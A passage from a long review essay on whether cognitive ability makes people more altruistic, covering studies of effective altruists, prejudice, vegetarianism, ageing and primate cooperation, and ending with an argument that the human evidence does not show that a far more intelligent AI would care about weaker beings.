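| Psychopathic traits | No clear difference | Lower |
| Recognising emotions in written statements | Lower | No clear difference |

Effective altruists therefore stood out for reasoning, while organ donors stood out for empathy. But when people chose between a smaller sum for themselves and a larger one for somebody else, the organ donors were more generous than the effective altruists.

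Law and colleagues then looked within each group to see whether people who scored higher on reasoning or empathy were also more altruistic. They combined the reasoning measures into one score and the empathy measures into another, then estimated the effect of each score among people who were equal on the other. The table lists the groups in which a higher score went with more altruism.

| | Higher empathy | Higher reasoning |
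|---|---|---|
| Approved of helping distant strangers where it does more good | Effective altruists | Effective altruists, controls |
| Chose a larger sum for others over a smaller one for themselves | Effective altruists, controls | None |
| Said that distant people matter as much as close ones | All three groups | Effective altruists |
| Said that charity should do the most good | None | Effective altruists, organ donors |
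| Chose effective charities over ineffective ones | Effective altruists, organ donors | Effective altruists, organ donors |
| Gave a larger share of income | Controls | None |
| Volunteered more | None | None |

People with higher reasoning scores were better at choosing where money should go, but they reported giving a smaller share of their income, among both effective altruists and controls. Law and colleagues suggest that reasoning may affect where people give more than how much they give, and that it may make them more aware of what else they could do with the money. In terms of the earlier condition for helping, α*B* > *c*, reasoning seems to help people find a larger benefit *B* for the same cost *c*, but that doesn't imply that they put more weight α on other people's welfare.

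These results are rather fragile. The table contains 42 estimates (seven outcomes, two scores and three groups), and about two would look significant by chance alone. When the researchers used a slightly different model, controls with higher reasoning scores did choose larger sums for other people. The reasoning score also only partly measures ability. It leaves out the cognitive reflection puzzles and relies mostly on what people say about their own thinking, with just one set of problems that have right answers.

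### What self-selected groups can show

A group of extreme altruists can show that a combination of traits is possible. The organ donors did worse than the controls on the reflection puzzles, so people don't need to be especially reflective to make a very costly gift to a stranger. (Some of the controls may have seen the puzzles before, because people on paid survey sites take many psychological tests.)

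It is much harder to learn from such groups how ability affects people in general. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 people of average ability and 3 in 10,000 people of high ability become effective altruists. The movement's members would score well above average, yet 9,997 in 10,000 very able people would not belong to it. Effective altruists also promote their movement as a way of thinking carefully about doing good, so it will attract people who enjoy careful thinking, just as a charity that organised sponsored runs would attract runners. Law and colleagues recruited through the movement's online forums and the philosopher Peter Singer's social media account, so they probably reached the members who most enjoy moral arguments.

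The link between reasoning and giving was negative among both effective altruists and controls. Selection could have produced the link among effective altruists, as with the students at Yale Law School, if some people join because they already give a lot and others because they like the ideas. That wouldn't explain the link among the controls, who hadn't joined the movement.

### Prejudice

*The Association of Cognitive Ability with Right-wing Ideological Attitudes and Prejudice* (Onraet, Van Hiel and colleagues, 2015) combined 23 samples with 27,011 people and found that more able people tend to be less prejudiced. The correlation was −0.19, and the true average is probably between −0.23 and −0.16. That is about as strong as the link between ability and recorded donations in Sweden. The correlation was strongest for ethnocentrism, a general hostility to other ethnic groups.

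Some of the largest studies measured ability in childhood and prejudice decades later, so prejudice is unlikely to have lowered the test scores. In *Bright Minds and Dark Attitudes*, Hodson and Busseri used two British samples totalling 15,874 people and found that those who scored lower as children expressed more racism as adults. They attribute this to two intermediate factors: people with lower scores were more likely to adopt right-wing views that stress order and authority, and they had less contact with other groups. If contact matters, part of the link may come from where able people study and work rather than from how they reason.

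Nearly all of this research relies on what people are willing to admit. More intelligent people may be quicker to notice that a question is about racism and to give a socially acceptable answer.

The result also depends on which groups the researchers ask about. In *Answering unresolved questions about the relationship between cognitive ability and prejudice*, Brandt and Crawford (2016) used a representative sample of 5,914 Americans and a much wider range of groups than usual. People with higher cognitive ability were less prejudiced against groups seen as liberal, unconventional and not chosen by their members. They were more prejudiced against groups seen as conservative, conventional and freely chosen, such as Christians, the military and big business (PsyPost's examples). Overall, people of higher and lower ability were about equally prejudiced, but against different groups.

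An average correlation between ability and "prejudice" can therefore mislead. Suppose that ability correlates at −0.2 with dislike of each liberal group and at 0.2 with dislike of each conservative one. The average will be −0.12 on a questionnaire about eight liberal groups and two conservative ones, but zero if there are five of each.

Brandt and Crawford show that able people aren't more tolerant in general, but this is weaker evidence about their concern for the vulnerable. Someone may dislike big business and the military because she thinks they harm less powerful people. Disliking people for what they chose to do is also different from disliking them for how they were born. But the result fits a simpler explanation, that everyone dislikes people who seem to hold opposing values and that able Americans are more liberal on social questions. In that case, their tolerance of minorities reflects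 political sympathy and may not extend to an unpopular group that their political allies dislike. The study's measure of ability is also narrow. Brandt told Medical Xpress (2016) that it was essentially a vocabulary test, and vocabulary depends on schooling.

### Equality in principle and in policy

Wodtke (2016), in *Are Smart People Less Racist?*, tested whether more able people's tolerance extends to support for action against inequality, using white respondents' answers to American surveys from 1972 to 2010. Those with greater verbal ability were less likely to express prejudice against black people, more likely to support racial integration in principle, and more likely to agree that black people face discrimination. But these attitudes were not matched by their views on policies to reduce racial inequality.

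| Policy | Support among white people with greater verbal ability |
|---|---|
| Laws against discrimination in housing | Generally no higher |
| Government aid for black people | Generally no higher |
| Tax incentives for businesses in largely black areas | Generally no higher |
| Extra spending on largely black schools | Generally no higher |
| Taking children by bus to schools in other areas to mix the races | Lower |
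| Preference for black people in hiring | Lower |

Wodtke compares two theories of these results. According to the "enlightenment" theory, ability makes people recognize that stereotypes are false and want equality. According to the "ideological refinement" theory, able members of a dominant group understand their own interests better. So they avoid crude prejudice because it would provoke resistance, and endorse equality in principle because they lose nothing by doing so. But they oppose measures that threaten their position, often by appealing to fair-sounding ideas such as individual merit.

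As with redistribution in Sweden, people may oppose a policy because they doubt that it works, so the results don't prove that able white Americans were protecting their interests. Doubt could reasonably explain attitudes to busing, which many people thought did more harm than good. It is a less convincing explanation for housing laws. A law that stops owners from refusing to sell to black buyers burdens a white person only if she wants to discriminate, and it is hard to see why someone who sincerely favoured integration would think it useless. She could still object on principle to restricting what owners do with their property.

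The differences between generations are also hard to reconcile with the enlightenment theory. Wodtke found that ability was associated with less prejudice mainly among white people born later in the century. Among those born well before the civil rights movement, the link was much weaker and sometimes absent. If good reasoning were enough to reveal that racial prejudice is wrong, it should have done so for earlier generations too. It seems more likely that able people quickly learn the attitudes of respectable people around them, as the able students in Minnesota may have done when they went to college.

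However, Onraet and colleagues include five North American samples from 1950 to 1952, with 550 people in total, in which ability correlated with ethnocentrism at about −0.24 on average. Wodtke notes that these were small convenience samples and that the scale also covered nationalism and isolationism, so a person could score high on it without being especially hostile to black people. His samples are far better for comparing generations, but the older results make it doubtful that the link with prejudice in general is new.

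### People with less ability

Attitudes to people with intellectual disabilities would be a more direct test of how able people regard those who reason less well than they do. Tolerance of ethnic minorities doesn't measure this, because members of an ethnic minority can be as capable as anyone else. Nobody chooses an intellectual disability, so if Brandt and Crawford's pattern carried over, more able people would be less prejudiced against those who have one. But the pattern might not carry over, because someone proud of her own intelligence could look down on people who lack it without being hostile to other ethnic groups.

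The experiment by Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues gives a small hint that intelligent people may give less weight to the welfare of less capable people, since intelligent players trusted their partners less when they knew those partners were less intelligent. But they may only have expected such partners to make more mistakes, which wouldn't mean they cared less about them. A more informative test would offer people of varying ability a choice between money for themselves and a larger benefit for a person with an intellectual disability, and then the same choice with a stranger who has no such disability. The difference between their two choices would show whether they give less weight to the welfare of someone less capable.

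### Childhood IQ and vegetarianism

Almost none of the evidence so far measures a sacrifice for a being less capable than the giver. Holding an opinion about another group requires no sacrifice, and kidney recipients are not, as a group, less capable than donors. Giving up meat comes closer, because vegetarians forgo food that most people enjoy and the animals can't give them anything in return.

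*IQ in childhood and vegetarianism in adulthood* (Gale, Deary and colleagues, 2007) followed 8,170 people born in Britain in one week of April 1970, who were tested at age 10 on vocabulary, verbal reasoning, memory for digits and matrices. At 30, 366 of them (4.5%) said they were vegetarian. The vegetarians had scored about 5 IQ points higher as children than the meat-eaters. Expressed as a correlation, as for the Swedish records, the difference is about 0.07, or about 0.15 if we assume that people give up meat once an underlying inclination passes a threshold.

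A third of the vegetarians (123) ate fish or chicken, though, and replacing beef with chicken can increase the number of animals killed, because a chicken provides much less meat than a cow. If concern for animals explained the higher scores, the strict vegetarians should probably have scored higher than those who ate fish or chicken, but the two groups' scores did not differ. The nine vegans, whose diet was the strictest, had an average childhood IQ of 95, nearly 10 points below the other vegetarians. With only nine people, chance can shift an average by about 10 points in either direction, so this is no reason to think vegans are less intelligent. The study also provides no support for a link between ability and stricter diets.

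More intelligent people might also become vegetarian because of their class or education. The table shows how much the odds of being vegetarian rose for each additional 15 IQ points when Gale and colleagues compared people who were alike in various ways.

| People of the same | Increase in the odds |
|---|---|
| (No adjustment) | 38% |
| Sex | 42% |
| Parents' social class | 35% |
| Own social class at 30 | 29% |
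| Qualifications | 16% |
| All of these | 20% |

The parents' class, a confounder, explains very little of the increase in vegetarianism with childhood ability. Qualifications explain more than half of it, but they come after the childhood tests, so they are mostly a mediator. Able children stay longer in education, where they may meet vegetarians and hear the arguments against eating meat. If so, ability leads to vegetarianism largely by putting people in places where it is common. Income made no difference, since the vegetarians earned about as much as everyone else.

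Health is a more serious alternative explanation, since someone who gives up meat to lower her cholesterol is not being altruistic. Gale and colleagues did the study because intelligent children grow up to have less heart disease, and they wanted to know whether a vegetarian diet could help explain that. They also suggest that vegetarianism may just be one of many matters of taste that vary with intelligence, like the choice of newspaper.

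Some findings suggest a moral motive. The vegetarians were almost twice as likely as others to work in education (17% against 9%), and more likely to work for charities or local government. Half of them thought the government should redistribute income, compared with 41% of the rest. But these differences between vegetarians and meat-eaters don't show that the *intelligent* vegetarians were the ones with moral reasons.

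High cognitive ability would rarely be enough to produce concern for animals, even if every vegetarian in Britain avoided meat for that reason. If 4.5% of people with an IQ of 100 are vegetarian and the odds rise by 38% for every 15 points, only about 8% of people with an IQ of 130 will be vegetarian.

### Children who give up meat on their own

When a child stops eating meat but the rest of the family still eats it, her choice is unlikely to reflect her parents' class or habits. Wilks, Sacchi and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Not to Eat Meat*, expected such children to be more reflective and more compassionate than others. They asked 385 American adults about their diet as children, then tested 236 children aged 8 to 11. Both groups answered four short puzzles, such as what place you are in if you overtake the runner in second place (second, not first). They also completed a scale of speciesism,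 the tendency to give beings less moral weight because of their species.

| | Gave up meat on their own | Had vegetarian relatives at home | Ate meat as children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults: puzzles solved, out of 4 | 2.16 | 2.24 | 2.29 |
| Adults: speciesism, from 1 to 7 | 1.29 | 1.51 | 2.19 |
| Children: puzzles solved, out of 4 | 1.08 | 1.11 | 0.93 |
| Children: speciesism, from 1 to 7 | 1.85 | 1.82 | 2.29 |

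Independent vegetarians, who had given up meat on their own, were no more reflective than anyone else in either sample, but they did seem to have moral reasons. Of the 111 adults among them, 92 said they had done it mainly for the animals and four for their health. Of the 64 children, 36 said it was mainly for the animals and two cited health. Wilks and colleagues point out that the adults may have come to remember their motives as more moral than they were.

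This doesn't contradict the British result, because the test was too crude to detect a small difference. People's answers to the four puzzles were not very consistent with each other, and such a short test is a much weaker measure of general intelligence than the British battery. The adult comparison is also flawed because the researchers recruited partly through vegetarian groups online, and 101 of the 177 adults who had eaten meat as children had since become vegetarian. But removing them revealed no difference in reflection.

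### Speciesism and reasoning

These samples also give a rough idea of whether reflective people are less speciesist. Vegetarians who had given up meat mainly for the animals scored about 0.8 standard deviations lower on speciesism than everyone else. If reflection and speciesism correlated at −0.2, these vegetarians should score about 0.16 standard deviations higher on the puzzles. Across adults and children combined, they scored 0.04 lower, with a margin of error of about 0.17. An observed correlation stronger than −0.2 is therefore unlikely, though the true link could be somewhat stronger because the puzzles measure reflection poorly. The adults were also far more liberal than most Americans, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

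The evidence on open-minded thinking, a willingness to change one's mind in response to evidence, is mixed. Wilks and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who had pledged at least 10% of their income to effective charities were more open-minded than the general public. Law and colleagues found no clear difference between effective altruists and controls, and among the effective altruists, those who were more open-minded donated and volunteered less. Neither result is specifically about animals.

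Several studies that Wilks and colleagues cite found that children value animals more, relative to humans, than adults do. Adults reason far better than children, so this is the opposite of what we would expect if better reasoning by itself widened the moral circle. But adults have also spent years eating meat and learning which animals count as food, and that may outweigh any effect of better reasoning on their concern for animals.

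## Whether a change in thinking or ability changes how much people give

Children and adults differ in much besides reasoning, so comparing them can't show how better reasoning would affect one person's giving. Nearly all the evidence so far has the same weakness because it compares different people. Even the Swedish twin studies compare one man with his brother. To find out whether people would give more if their own ability rose, researchers need to change how people think, or follow the same people as their ability changes.

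### Hurrying and distracting people

Experimenters can't temporarily make people more intelligent, but they can make it harder for people to think carefully. Some give people only a few seconds to decide how much to share, or make them hold a seven-digit number in memory while they decide. Others tire people out with a demanding task first, or encourage them to follow their intuition. A comparison group gets more time or an easier number.

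Much of this work tests the social heuristics hypothesis, which holds that cooperation becomes a habit because people usually meet again in everyday life, so cooperating tends to benefit them. People follow this habit when they decide quickly, but thinking longer lets them notice that a one-shot game is different. Thinking should therefore reduce "pure" cooperation, which can't benefit the player, but not "strategic" cooperation, which can. Rand (2016), in *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, pooled 67 studies with 17,647 participants and found this pattern. Pure cooperation was 17.3% higher when the experimenters promoted intuition, while strategic cooperation did not differ significantly. If the hypothesis is right, and more able people think more before they act, greater ability could make people less generous to strangers who can't repay them.

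A stricter reanalysis in 2020 found a much smaller effect. It covered 82 experiments with 29,315 participants and included only one-shot games in which players choose at the same time. The table shows how much promoting intuition increased cooperation.

| Experiments included | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rand's, leaving out people who ignored the instructions | About 6 |
| Rand's, counting everyone | About 4 |
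| All 82 in the reanalysis, counting everyone | 2.2 |
| Without six that told people to rely on emotion | 1.0 |
| Only those registered in advance | 0.8 |

The last two figures could easily be due to chance. Excluding people who miss the deadline can bias the comparison because they differ from those who meet it. Suppose confused players are slow and seldom cooperate. Dropping everyone who misses the deadline removes many confused players from the hurried group but none from the other group. The hurried group then looks more cooperative even if the deadline changed nobody's choice.

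The effect was about 15 points larger in the six experiments on emotion than in the experiments with a deadline. But telling people to rely on emotion over reason may both reduce thinking and hint at which choice the experimenter would like. If the real effect is one point, a single experiment would need about 50,000 participants to have a good chance of detecting it.

Another meta-analysis from 2020 covered dictator games and donations, which are a cleaner test of altruism. It combined 60 experiments on 12,574 people. Promoting intuition reduced giving by 0.015 standard deviations, and the true average probably lies between a fall of 0.07 and a rise of 0.04. In the Rutgers dictator game, 0.015 standard deviations would be 4 cents out of $10.

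An average near zero could result from opposite effects in different people. Thirteen of the 60 experiments found a significant effect, compared with about three expected by chance, but eight were in one direction and five in the other. The size of the stakes, the participants' sex, the kind of participant and the country did not explain the variation. The evidence was mixed on whether intuition makes people more generous when they decide what to take instead of what to give.

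The researchers then ran an experiment that should work even if some people are impulsively selfish and others impulsively generous. Either kind of person would need willpower to resist that impulse, so choosing between their own money and someone else's should leave them with less willpower. The researchers found no evidence that it did.

### First and second thoughts

The experiments above compare a hurried group with an unhurried one, so they can't show whether any particular person changed her mind. In *Intuition Rather Than Deliberation Determines Selfish and Prosocial Choices* (2021), Bago, Bonnefon and De Neys recorded each person's choice before and after she had time to think. In the first of their seven studies, 112 Hungarian students repeatedly split 100 points, worth about a dollar, with a stranger. A student might choose between keeping 61 points and keeping 51. She had four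 seconds to make a first choice while remembering a pattern of crosses in a grid, and then as long as she liked to reconsider.

| First choice | Final choice | Share of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Selfish | 42.8% |
| Fair | Fair | 39.6% |
| Selfish | Fair | 8.8% |
| Fair | Selfish | 7.6% |

About 85% of students' final selfish choices, and 82% of their final fair ones, matched their first choices. Students changed about one decision in six, and changes from selfish to fair nearly cancelled out changes from fair to selfish. That may be why experiments that compare group averages find so little difference.

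Students might have kept their first answers to look consistent. To check, Bago and colleagues had another 82 students choose only once, with no deadline and nothing to remember. These students made the selfish choice 43% of the time, compared with 50% for the final choices in the main study, a difference that could be due to chance.

The same 82 students took only 2.5 seconds per choice on average, about half a second longer than the hurried students. Choosing between 61 points and 51 doesn't require much thought. Thinking longer could matter more for a harder question, such as whether to give a tenth of one's income to people abroad.

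### Thinking longer and being abler

All these experiments change how much of their ability people use for a few seconds, but not the ability itself. A more able person may already have read more about poverty, made different friends and often thought about what she owes to strangers. Those experiences can still shape a decision she makes in four seconds, so a quick answer can express a view she formed over years.

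The experiments limit how much of the link between ability and giving could come from the thinking people do as they decide. Suppose that remembering a long number temporarily lowers a person's reasoning by one standard deviation. In the Swedish survey, each standard deviation of ability was associated with 0.15 standard deviations more giving. If thinking at the moment of choice caused that whole difference, distracted people should give 0.15 standard deviations less. The largest average fall that fits the dictator experiments is about 0.07, so this thinking could account for at most half of the link.

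This limit is less firm because extra mistakes could hide part of a real fall in generosity. If people mean to give 28% but distraction makes them choose at random in 5% of decisions, the average gift rises to about 29%, an increase of roughly 0.04 standard deviations.

### Why older people give more

Ageing lowers people's reasoning speed and memory by much more than most students differ from one another, and the decline lasts. If ability strongly increased altruism, older people should give less than younger ones, unless something else made up for the decline.

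In experiments, older people give more than younger people. Sparrow, Swirsky and colleagues (2021), in *Aging and altruism*, combined 16 studies that compared people aged 60 or over with people aged 35 or under. The older groups were more altruistic by 0.61 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen older person would be more altruistic than a randomly chosen younger one about two-thirds of the time. If the older people scored 1.5 standard deviations lower on reasoning tests, and giving rises by 0.15 standard deviations for each standard deviation of ability, they should have given about 0.2 standard deviations less. Other differences between the groups must then have outweighed any effect of ability.

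Older people often have more money, which probably explains part of the gap in giving between older and younger people, but not all of it. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Older Adults More Prosocial Than Younger Adults?*, combined 46 studies of a wider range of kind acts and found a smaller gap of 0.31. It was significant only in studies where the older group had higher socioeconomic status, at 0.41. Where the two groups had similar status, the gap was still 0.25, though that could have been due to chance. Sparrow and colleagues also found that neither income nor education clearly explained why the gap varied between their studies.

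The gap also depends on what people are asked to give up. Li and colleagues found a difference of 0.53 for sharing, which mostly involved money, but no clear difference for helping or comforting. They also describe an experiment in which older people were less willing than younger ones to donate their time. A 75-year-old may have more savings than a 25-year-old but fewer years left, which would make money easier for her to give up and time harder.

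Motives may change with age too. *Does emotional empathy increase with age?* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) describes a meta-analysis in which older adults had more emotional empathy than younger ones. But more empathy doesn't necessarily mean more concern for people in other countries. In *Older adults across the globe exhibit increased prosocial behavior* (2021), older people donated more than younger people but favoured national charities over international ones.

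These studies still compare different people. Sparrow told PsyPost that the gap could reflect when people were born rather than their age, since today's 70-year-olds may have been just as generous at 25. Studies that include middle-aged people also suggest a weaker trend. *Age differences in prosociality across the adult lifespan* combined 120 samples with 103,829 people and found only small effects of age.

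### The same people as their memory declines

Following the same people over time avoids confusing the effects of age with differences between generations. James found in 2011 that older people's donations fell as their cognition declined. A later analysis of the US Health and Retirement Study, which interviews the same older people repeatedly, shows that the change can be small. Interviewers read out ten nouns and asked people to recall them about five minutes later. They also asked whether the household had given at least $500 to charity in the past year, and 46% said yes. The analysis used 85,607 interviews from five rounds between 1998 and 2006, and adjusted for income, wealth and education.

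| Comparison | Difference in the odds of giving |
|---|---|
| Someone who remembers one more word on average than another person | 16% higher |
| The same person when she remembers one word fewer than her own average | 4% lower |

For someone with a 46% chance of giving, the first difference raises the chance to about 50% and the second lowers it to about 45%. The change within a person is therefore about a quarter as large as the difference between people. If these estimates are taken at face value, most of the link between memory and giving comes from other differences between people with good and bad memories.

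But a ten-word memory test is noisy, and measurement error shrinks the effect estimated from changes within a person, just as it does in comparisons between twins. If only 30% of the variation around a person's average reflected real change in memory, the true effect would be more than three times the within-person estimate, and correcting for this would bring the two estimates close together.

A real fall in donations also wouldn't prove that people had come to care less. In the same survey, religious attendance explained most of the drop in giving at the oldest ages, while cognitive decline explained only a small part. When people attended ten fewer services a year than usual, their odds of giving were 17% lower, probably in part because they heard fewer of their church's appeals for donations. Illness may also matter. In *Donative Behavior at the End of Life*, Rosen and a co-author argue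 that the late fall in giving comes largely from approaching death rather than age. Since memory often deteriorates in the last years of life, approaching death could lower both test scores and donations.

Declining memory also makes money harder to manage. People in the early stages of dementia may sign contracts they don't understand, and some eventually hand their finances over to a spouse. Someone who forgets to post a cheque looks the same in a survey as someone who has stopped caring about the charity.

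Impaired judgement might increase giving. *Increased Financial Altruism is Associated with Alzheimer's Disease Neurocognitive Profile* (2022) tested 67 older adults with a task in which they could give money away. According to the Keck School of Medicine of USC, those who gave more did worse on tests sensitive to early Alzheimer's disease, but no worse on other tests. The sample is small, and the researchers are now following people over time to see whether their giving changes.

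The kind of test may matter even among healthy people. *Cognitive skills in the charitable giving decisions of the elderly* (James, 2011) compared the donations of 331 cognitively normal people, aged 76 on average, with their scores on 18 narrow tests. Only tests of spatial memory and drawing predicted whether they gave. That could be a coincidence, because even if 18 independent tests had no link with giving, there would be a 60% chance that at least one looked significant.

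The condition for helping, α*B* > *c*, can largely reconcile the experiments with the surveys. In an experiment, the researcher gives an older person money and asks how much she wants to share. The choice takes almost no initiative, so greater wealth (a lower *c*) or stronger feeling (a higher α) can increase the gift. At home she has to hear an appeal, judge the charity and remember to pay, and declining ability makes each step harder (a higher *c*). Sparrow and colleagues found a smaller age gap in studies with the oldest participants. This fits the account, because physical and mental resources tend to decline most at those ages. But neither the experiments nor the surveys show that losing ability changes how much people care about others.

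### Test scores and cooperation across generations

Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three IQ points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, which psychologists call the Flynn effect. If ability makes people more altruistic, later generations should be more altruistic than earlier ones.

Yuan, Spadaro and colleagues (2022), in *Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?*, looked for a trend in prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games. They combined 511 studies with 63,342 participants from 1956 to 2017 and found a slight rise in cooperation. The supplement to *Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?* gives the slope as 0.006 a year in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the rate of cooperation. If the rate was 40% in 1956, the log-odds 61 years later would be

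ln(0.40/0.60) + 61 × 0.006 ≈ −0.04,

which corresponds to a rate of about 49%.

The rise in cooperation from 40% to 49%, about 0.18 standard deviations, happens to be almost exactly what we would expect if higher ability made people cooperate more. Over 61 years, IQ gains of three points a decade add up to about 18 points, or 1.2 standard deviations. If each standard deviation of ability raises cooperation by 0.15 standard deviations, cooperation should rise by 0.18.

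The match is very weak evidence that one caused the other, because any two things that rise steadily over the same period will be correlated. Yuan and colleagues found that American cooperation also rose with national wealth, income inequality, city living and the share of people living alone, and they warn that such correlations may be spurious.

The same reasoning can also lead to the opposite conclusion. In Dawson's British survey, people with higher cognitive ability were more trusting, so rising ability should have made Americans trust each other more. Instead, their trust in strangers fell over several decades.

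It is also unclear whether the players' own ability rose by 18 points. Nearly all the samples were college students, and American colleges took in a much larger share of young people in 2017 than in 1956. As colleges became less selective, their students' average ability could have risen more slowly than the population's. Testing whether cooperation rose fastest when and where test scores did would be more informative, but the timing of the American rise in cooperation is too uncertain for that. One analysis showed cooperation increasing between 1968 and 1999 and then levelling off, while a more flexible analysis showed no clear change in any single period.

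Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Changes in Cooperation Among Strangers in Chinese Society*, found a larger rise over a shorter time in China. They combined 254 studies with 29,249 participants from 1999 to 2019. They suggest rising intelligence as one possible reason, based partly on results from the repeated prisoner's dilemmas, but those results may reflect foresight more than concern for strangers.

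### Changing children's surroundings

Randomised trials can avoid the problems of comparing trends. In a trial published in 2020, Kosse and colleagues randomly offered some German primary-school children from disadvantaged families a mentor, a volunteer who spent time with the child regularly for about a year. The programme made the children more prosocial. Because the offers were random, differences in family background are unlikely to explain the result.

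Higher ability is unlikely to explain the change. Suppose a mentoring programme increases prosociality by 0.2 standard deviations, and each additional standard deviation of ability increases it by 0.15 standard deviations. To explain the whole increase, the children's ability would have to rise by 1.3 standard deviations, or about 20 IQ points. A year of regular outings is very unlikely to do that, even if it raises test scores a little. Children seem able to become more considerate through the people they spend time with, without first becoming much better at reasoning.

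The opposite experiment would raise people's ability and then measure how much they give. Longer schooling comes closest, since it usually raises test scores. The Swedish school reform that Elinder describes doesn't seem to have made pupils more generous as adults, but it could have had an effect too small to notice. If it raised IQ by three points, the slope from the twin comparison implies a rise of only about 0.9 percentage points in the share of people who give to charity.

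School also affects pupils' friends, later income and ideas about society, so even a clear rise in giving wouldn't show that ability had caused it. If altruism rises by 0.15 standard deviations for each standard deviation of IQ, a programme that raised IQ by three points and changed nothing else would increase altruism by 0.03 standard deviations. Researchers would need to randomise about 35,000 people to have a good chance of detecting that.

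## What the human evidence implies for other intelligent agents

Researchers have not yet tested whether making people more intelligent leads them to give more. Even so, the link between ability and altruism among humans can seem to suggest that an agent far more intelligent than any person, such as a future AI system, would care more about weaker beings, including us. This argument has five steps.

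1. More intelligent people are somewhat more altruistic than others.
2. If one person became more intelligent, she would therefore become more altruistic.
3. This would continue far beyond the highest human ability.
4. It would also happen in agents that don't share human emotions, upbringing or dependence on each other.
5. The extra altruism would reach beings much weaker than the agent, which can't repay it.

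Many people seem to accept the conclusion without examining the reasoning behind it. In *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) ran nine studies with 3,895 participants, mainly British. In one study, 362 people read about a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI, and then about a breakthrough that made the agent far more intelligent. The researchers told participants that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever those were. Participants rated the agent's moral competence and moral motivation from 1 to 7, both before and after the breakthrough. Moral competence covered knowing moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes and explaining judgements. Moral motivation covered wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair.

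| Change in rating after the breakthrough | Tom | OmegaAI |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | +2.4 | +2.5 |
| Moral motivation | +0.8 | +1.8 |
| Trustworthiness | +0.2 (not significant) | +2.0 |
| Danger | +0.5 | −0.4 |

It is reasonable to expect a more intelligent agent to understand moral norms better. But participants also expected it to *want* to help more, although the definition of intelligence they had just read did not specify the agent's goals, and this expectation was stronger for the machine than for the man. The results on danger varied between studies. In another study, people expected extra intelligence to make the AI both more trustworthy and more dangerous.

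These ratings measure what people believe, and that belief may be roughly right about current AI systems for a reason unrelated to intelligence. Myers and Everett cite evidence that more capable systems tend to match human moral judgements better, but they attribute this largely to developers deliberately training them to behave well. If companies give their most capable systems the most training of this kind, that training is a confounder, as upbringing is among people.

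### Extending the trend beyond human ability

Neither the experiments on hurried decisions nor the studies of ageing found clear evidence that extra ability makes any one person more altruistic. Suppose it does, and each standard deviation of ability adds 0.15 standard deviations of altruism, as in the Swedish survey. An agent 10 standard deviations above the human average in ability, equivalent to an IQ of 250, would then be 1.5 standard deviations above average in altruism. About 7% of people are already that altruistic. Only 4.5% of the 30-year-olds in the British study were vegetarian, so even if all of them were among the most altruistic 7%, about a third of that group still ate meat. Taken literally, the human trend predicts an agent no kinder than many people who eat animals.

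There is also no good reason to expect a straight line. Let *z* be ability in standard deviations from the average, and suppose that the true relationship is

altruism = 0.15*z* − 0.02*z*².

For people within two standard deviations of the average, this differs from a straight line by at most 0.08 standard deviations, and a study would need about 10,000 participants to have a good chance of detecting the bend. Yet altruism now peaks at an IQ of about 156, and an agent at *z* = 10 is half a standard deviation *less* altruistic than the average person. (IQ scores also lose their meaning at this level, because they rank people against other people.)

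A deeper problem is that the slope only describes how people differ from the human average. We can write altruism as *h* + 0.15*z*, where *h* is the concern of a person of average ability. Comparing people can't show where *h* comes from, because nearly all of them have human emotions and grew up in somebody's care. If an agent starts with no concern, we can't infer from the human slope whether extra ability would give it any. Comparing species is more informative, because they differ in both intelligence and way of life.

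### Which primates help each other

Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014), in *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, tested 24 groups from 15 primate species, including lemurs, monkeys, apes and Swiss kindergarten children. They put food on a board outside each group's enclosure. An animal could bring the food within reach of the others by pulling a handle and holding it, but the handle was too far from the food for the animal to take any itself, and the board slid away as soon as it let go. The animals first learned to use the handle to get food for themselves. To rule out animals that pulled the handle for fun, the researchers also ran sessions without food, and counted only the animals that pulled significantly more often when there was food to give.

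They then looked for the feature of each species that best predicted how often its members fed each other, allowing for how closely the species are related. They used brain size as a proxy for cognitive ability. The table shows how much worse each feature did than the best one. A gap of *d* means that the best feature has about e^(*d*/2) times as much support.

| Feature of the species | Without humans | With humans |
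|---|---|---|
| Infant care by others besides the mother | 0 | 0 |
| Pair bonds | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Tolerance of others at food | 18.4 | 20.8 |
| Brain size | 19.9 | 29.3 |
| Bonds between females | 20.5 | 24.3 |
| Cooperative hunting | 23.6 | 29.4 |
| Bonds between males | 23.8 | 29.4 |

Among the non-human species, shared infant care had about 20,000 times as much support as brain size as an explanation for helping. Larger-brained species helped slightly less, though this link was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for infant care. Lion tamarins, small monkeys that share the care of their young, supplied food in nearly 99% of trials in one session. The children fitted the same pattern, within one standard deviation of the line for the other primates. Humans may therefore be unusually helpful because their ancestors raised children together rather than because they were unusually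 clever.

The evidence is weaker than a factor of 20,000 suggests. Eleven of the 15 species were represented by a single group. According to *Proactive prosociality in a cooperatively breeding corvid, the azure-winged magpie (Cyanopica cyana)*, all the cooperatively breeding non-human species in the sample belong to one family of monkeys, so another trait peculiar to that family could explain their generosity. *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids* lists experiments on other animals with mixed results. Chimpanzees and ravens, both known for their intelligence, showed no tendency to help. Neither did meerkats or, in a different experiment, cotton-top tamarins, although both species share infant care. African grey parrots, which are also intelligent, did help.

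Intelligence and helpfulness may also have a common origin in humans. Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution*, argue that shared childcare, helpless babies and large brains reinforced each other. *Fundamental problems with the cooperative breeding hypothesis* disputes the link to large brains, since the monkeys that share infant care have small brains for their size. If the link is real, shared childcare could have made our ancestors both kinder and cleverer, and an agent that became clever in some other way would not have gone through the process that made us kind.

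Evolution also favoured helpers for particular reasons. *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* notes that animals that breed cooperatively often care for relatives, and that their group sometimes punishes those who don't help. A machine has no relatives, and it may be too powerful to punish.

### When the weaker party can't repay

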